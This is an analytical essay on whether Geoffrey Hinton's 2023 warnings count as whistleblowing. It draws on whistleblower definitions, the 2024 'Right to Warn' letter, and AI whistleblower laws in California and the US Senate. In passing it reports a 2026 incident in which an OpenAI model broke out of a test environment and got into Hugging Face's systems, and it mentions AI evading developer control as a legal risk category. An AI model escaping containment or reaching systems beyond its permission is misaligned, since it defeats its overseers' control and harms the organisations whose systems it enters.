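Bengio and Hinton differed in their concerns as well as their temperament. Bengio mainly worried that people would use chatbots to destabilise democracies, spread disinformation and carry out cyberattacks, whereas Hinton mainly worried that AI would act against people by itself. Unlike Hinton, Bengio had also signed the pause letter. Mitchell's criticism applied less to Bengio, because he had been talking for years about job losses, automated weapons and biased data. At the end of May both men signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction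 from A.I." should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed it too, according to Fortune (2023).

Hinton told the Guardian that the White House, Elon Musk and Bernie Sanders had asked to hear from him. These requests show interest more than agreement. Musk had signed the pause letter. Sanders, as Royle notes, had recently proposed a tax on robots to protect workers' jobs, which addresses unemployment rather than an AI takeover. Whittaker saw this kind of attention as part of the problem. She said people had ignored the women who spoke first and were now telling themselves that "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true".

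Other commentators thought an insider's warning was valuable even if it came late. The Associated Press' *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023) noted that Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger had all warned about AI, but that the concerns of researchers inside the field were getting particular attention. A commentary from the IET, a British engineering institution, defended his decision to leave first. It argued that if a senior Google employee made political and moral judgements about AI, people would always wonder whom he was speaking for. It also said his departure was not a "re-run" of Gebru's and Mitchell's. Google's reaction supports this view. Dean, who had told staff that Gebru's paper was not good enough, responded to Hinton's exit with a mild statement that the company remained "committed to a responsible approach to AI".

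Olson criticised Hinton but hoped he would encourage others to speak, and she found one early sign of this. Catherine Olsson, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, tweeted that she often thought about when she would quit, and that "this move will influence me". One tweet is weak evidence that others would speak, and Olsson was writing about leaving, whereas Whittaker wanted people to stay and organise.

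In April 2025 Hinton and Mitchell both signed an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from leaving the control of its nonprofit parent. More than 30 people signed, including nine former OpenAI employees (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). The signatories argued that the change would remove safeguards on artificial general intelligence and break the company's duty to the public. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would be strengthened and that the restructured business would be a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic. Mitchell could sign without withdrawing what she had said about Hinton. The letter was about who controls a powerful company, which worried both of them, and this time Hinton was willing to oppose one by name.

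## Does the word "whistleblower" fit what Hinton did?

By the usual definitions, Hinton was not a whistleblower in May 2023. He had worked at Google for ten years, but he did not accuse the company of anything, and his argument did not depend on secrets. The best case for using the word anyway is that some grave dangers involve no illegal conduct, as AI company employees argued in 2024 with Hinton's support.

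### Two definitions

Researchers most often use the definition that two American management scholars, Near and Miceli, gave in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985). They defined whistleblowing as the disclosure, by current or former members of an organisation, of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers". The disclosure must go to someone who may be able to act on it. They added that whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice themselves.

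Near and Miceli use "illegitimate" in a technical sense taken from the sociologist Max Weber. An organisation's actions are legitimate if its members and society accept that it has the authority to take them. For example, some firms used to require staff to buy their products, and this stopped being legitimate once employees refused to accept the rule. People blow the whistle when they report a practice they believe to be illegitimate, but merely suggesting improvements to actions they dislike is a different kind of dissent.

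Legal definitions tend to be narrower. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects people who report "breaches" of EU rules in certain areas, such as product safety and public health. A breach is conduct that is unlawful under those rules or defeats their purpose. People must have learned of the breach through their work, though they may have since left the job. They can report a reasonable suspicion, including of a breach that has not happened yet but very likely will.

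The directive is stricter about going public. It normally protects people who do so only if they first reported the breach to the authorities and saw no appropriate action within a set time. It makes an exception for an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as a risk of irreversible damage.

### Hinton's case in May 2023

Hinton was clearly an insider, since he had just left Google and both definitions include former employees. He also lacked the authority Near and Miceli had in mind. He was eminent but could not have ordered Google to stop building language models.

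The word "whistleblower" is hard to apply to Hinton because it implies wrongdoing, and he did not think Google had done anything wrong. He did not conclude that it is immoral to build something that could take control from people, though a listener might.

Near and Miceli describe whistleblowing as a sequence of four decisions. An observer decides that an activity is wrong, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the activity, and then whether to punish the person who complained. Hinton never decided that Google was doing something wrong, so Google had no reported activity to stop and no complainant to punish. The EU directive would have helped him even less, because no EU law in 2023 prohibited building AI that might one day be too intelligent to control.

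He did not reveal non-public information either. Near and Miceli only imply this requirement with the word "disclosure", but another definition, quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, begins with "the voluntary release of non-public information, as a moral protest". Any expert could check Hinton's main argument, about copying weights, without having worked at Google. GPT-4 was a competitor's product, and Google had already announced PaLM. He came closest to revealing inside knowledge when he described his work on low-power hardware, but he presented it as a general lesson about learning. He did not disclose what he and Pichai said on their call.

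His audience is less of an obstacle to calling him a whistleblower. Television viewers cannot regulate a company, but they can put pressure on people who do, and Near and Miceli noted that most case studies of whistleblowers were about people who went public. To go public under the directive, he would have needed the exception for irreversible damage. Human extinction would surely qualify, but he had no breach to report.

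Hinton had little reason to fear retaliation, since he was retiring anyway. The word "whistleblower" suits Gebru better, because she made her accusations while still at Google and then lost her job. But retaliation matters less than the other tests, because Near and Miceli do not include it in their definition, and someone can be a whistleblower even if their employer does not retaliate.

### The case for a wider sense

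These definitions are all based on misconduct. But the public also needs to hear about dangers, and a company can create a serious danger while obeying every rule. This is most likely with a new technology, because legislators have not had time to write rules for it. This point was one of the main arguments of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published on 4 June 2024. The 13 signatories were current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Hinton endorsed the letter, along with Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

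The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that concerned them "are not yet regulated". They said that AI companies know a lot about the risks of their systems that outsiders do not, and have only weak obligations to tell governments about it. They asked the companies to commit to four things:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by interfering with financial benefits they have already earned.
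2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let current and former employees raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

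The last request is the boldest, because it covers confidential information. The signatories accepted that people should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go public. This resembles the EU's rule on public disclosure, except that the disclosure must concern a risk rather than a breach.

The first request reflected what had happened at OpenAI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left the company in 2024 and signed the letter. He refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage OpenAI, although refusing put at risk nearly $2 million in company equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

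Hinton's position was much more comfortable than Kokotajlo's. The restraint he described at Google was his own reluctance to harm his employer, and he could end it by retiring. Kokotajlo could not free himself by leaving, because leaving triggered the agreement. Hinton said on CNN that it is easier to voice concerns "if you leave the company first". That was true for him, but leaving could be expensive for somebody in Kokotajlo's position.

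Unlike Hinton, the signatories also made an accusation when they said that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Employers control such agreements, and the signatories plainly thought them illegitimate. On that point the letter fits Near and Miceli's definition, even though the signatories included no leaked documents and did not specify which companies' agreements they meant. Hinton's endorsement shows that he wanted better protection for people who speak up, but it does not mean that he needed that protection himself.

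Another argument for the wider sense is that an insider's judgement can itself be news. When someone with Hinton's experience said he was worried, the public learned something about what well-informed people believed, and it would have learned less from an equally good argument by a stranger.

This is a good reason to pay attention to him, but I would not stretch it into a definition.

Near and Miceli open their paper with an employee who tells the press that managers refuse to correct flaws in a nuclear power plant. An authority can respond by inspecting the plant. Other experts could only argue with Hinton's claim that digital models may be better learners than brains, not check it by inspection. Nick Bostrom had also warned about superintelligent machines years earlier, as a philosopher, and people can take him seriously without calling him a whistleblower.

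Hinton's own phrase, "sort of blow the whistle", is easier to defend than the label "whistleblower". The phrase is an idiom for raising an alarm, which he did, whereas "whistleblower" leads people to expect that the speaker has evidence of wrongdoing.

### What AI whistleblower laws cover

Lawmakers have partly accepted the argument that a danger need not be illegal to be worth reporting. The California Legislature's *CA SB53*, which the governor signed in September 2025, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The risk must be that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as help with making a biological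 weapon, or a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. That last possibility is close to what Hinton feared, and an employee can report it without showing that anyone broke a law.

However, this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or the public. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) also criticizes the law but credits it with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post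 notices of employees' rights.

Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, introduced a broader bill in the U.S. Senate, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It went to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed no further action as of June 2026. That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote.

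The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support it but want changes. They object to wording about a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, because an employer could cite even a cosmetic response to argue that the employee had no protection. As written, the bill protects reports to Congress, regulators, law enforcement and people inside the company. They want it to protect public disclosure too, when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

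Hinton would have had trouble qualifying as a whistleblower under either text, even if both had been law in 2023, because he spoke on television and the danger he described was not specific. Sayidali and colleagues discuss a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They imagine an employee who had seen this risk beforehand and told the government, and they think it unclear whether existing law would have protected that person. Such an employee could have identified the model and the test, whereas Hinton was talking about systems that nobody had built yet.

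New regulation could also make more of these dangers illegal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in December 2026 that would create a regulator for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. If one of them passes, an employee who thinks a model is dangerous will more often be able to report a broken rule.

### A resignation that did accuse

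Jacob Coxon came closer than Hinton to the ordinary meaning of "whistleblower" when Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. He had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He said that staff at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said that staff at Anthropic did understand the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. ABC11's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

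Coxon named his employers and said they were doing something wrong, which Hinton had declined to do. His accusation was moral rather than legal, which Near and Miceli's definition allows. He mainly disclosed what his colleagues believed, and two of them confirmed parts of it while still employed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

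Hubinger's number was not shocking by itself. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad from losing control of AI. The admission that Anthropic had no plan was more informative, because it came from someone whose job was to help make one. That admission is also the best recent example of an insider's judgement being news. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". ABC11 reports that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

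### How Hinton's view of the companies changed

In 2023 Hinton told CNN that technology companies were the most likely to see how to keep AI under control. By November 2026 he was much harsher about the men who run some of them. International Business Times' *A Pioneer In AI is Wondering Whether Humanity Might Be Better Off* (2026) quotes a Guardian interview in which he said that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman "understand the risks" and do not care. "They'd rather have the money," he said, adding that this was his belief.

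These statements are compatible, because a company can be the most able to solve a problem and still be unwilling to. Hinton saw the conflict in 2023, when he told the Guardian that the law required Google to serve its shareholders. The letter he endorsed in 2024 said that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and in 2025 he signed the letter opposing OpenAI's restructuring. Over time, he moved from describing an incentive to accusing particular people of giving in to it.

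This brings him closer to the ordinary meaning because he was now alleging wrongdoing. Knowingly risking other people's lives for money is immoral by almost anyone's standards. But it also takes him further from that meaning, because he had never worked for Meta, OpenAI or any of Musk's companies, and none of the three men runs Google. He could only infer their motives, and he offered the claim as a belief. He was a critic with unusual expertise, but he would have been a whistleblower if he had said this about Google and could describe what he had seen there.

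Hinton did not use the phrase "blow the whistle" in the interview remarks that International Business Times quotes, though he may have used it elsewhere since 2023. He compared the Hugging Face break-in to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, as a warning of something worse. He also said he was not a "doomer", but that people might have been "better off never developing" AI.
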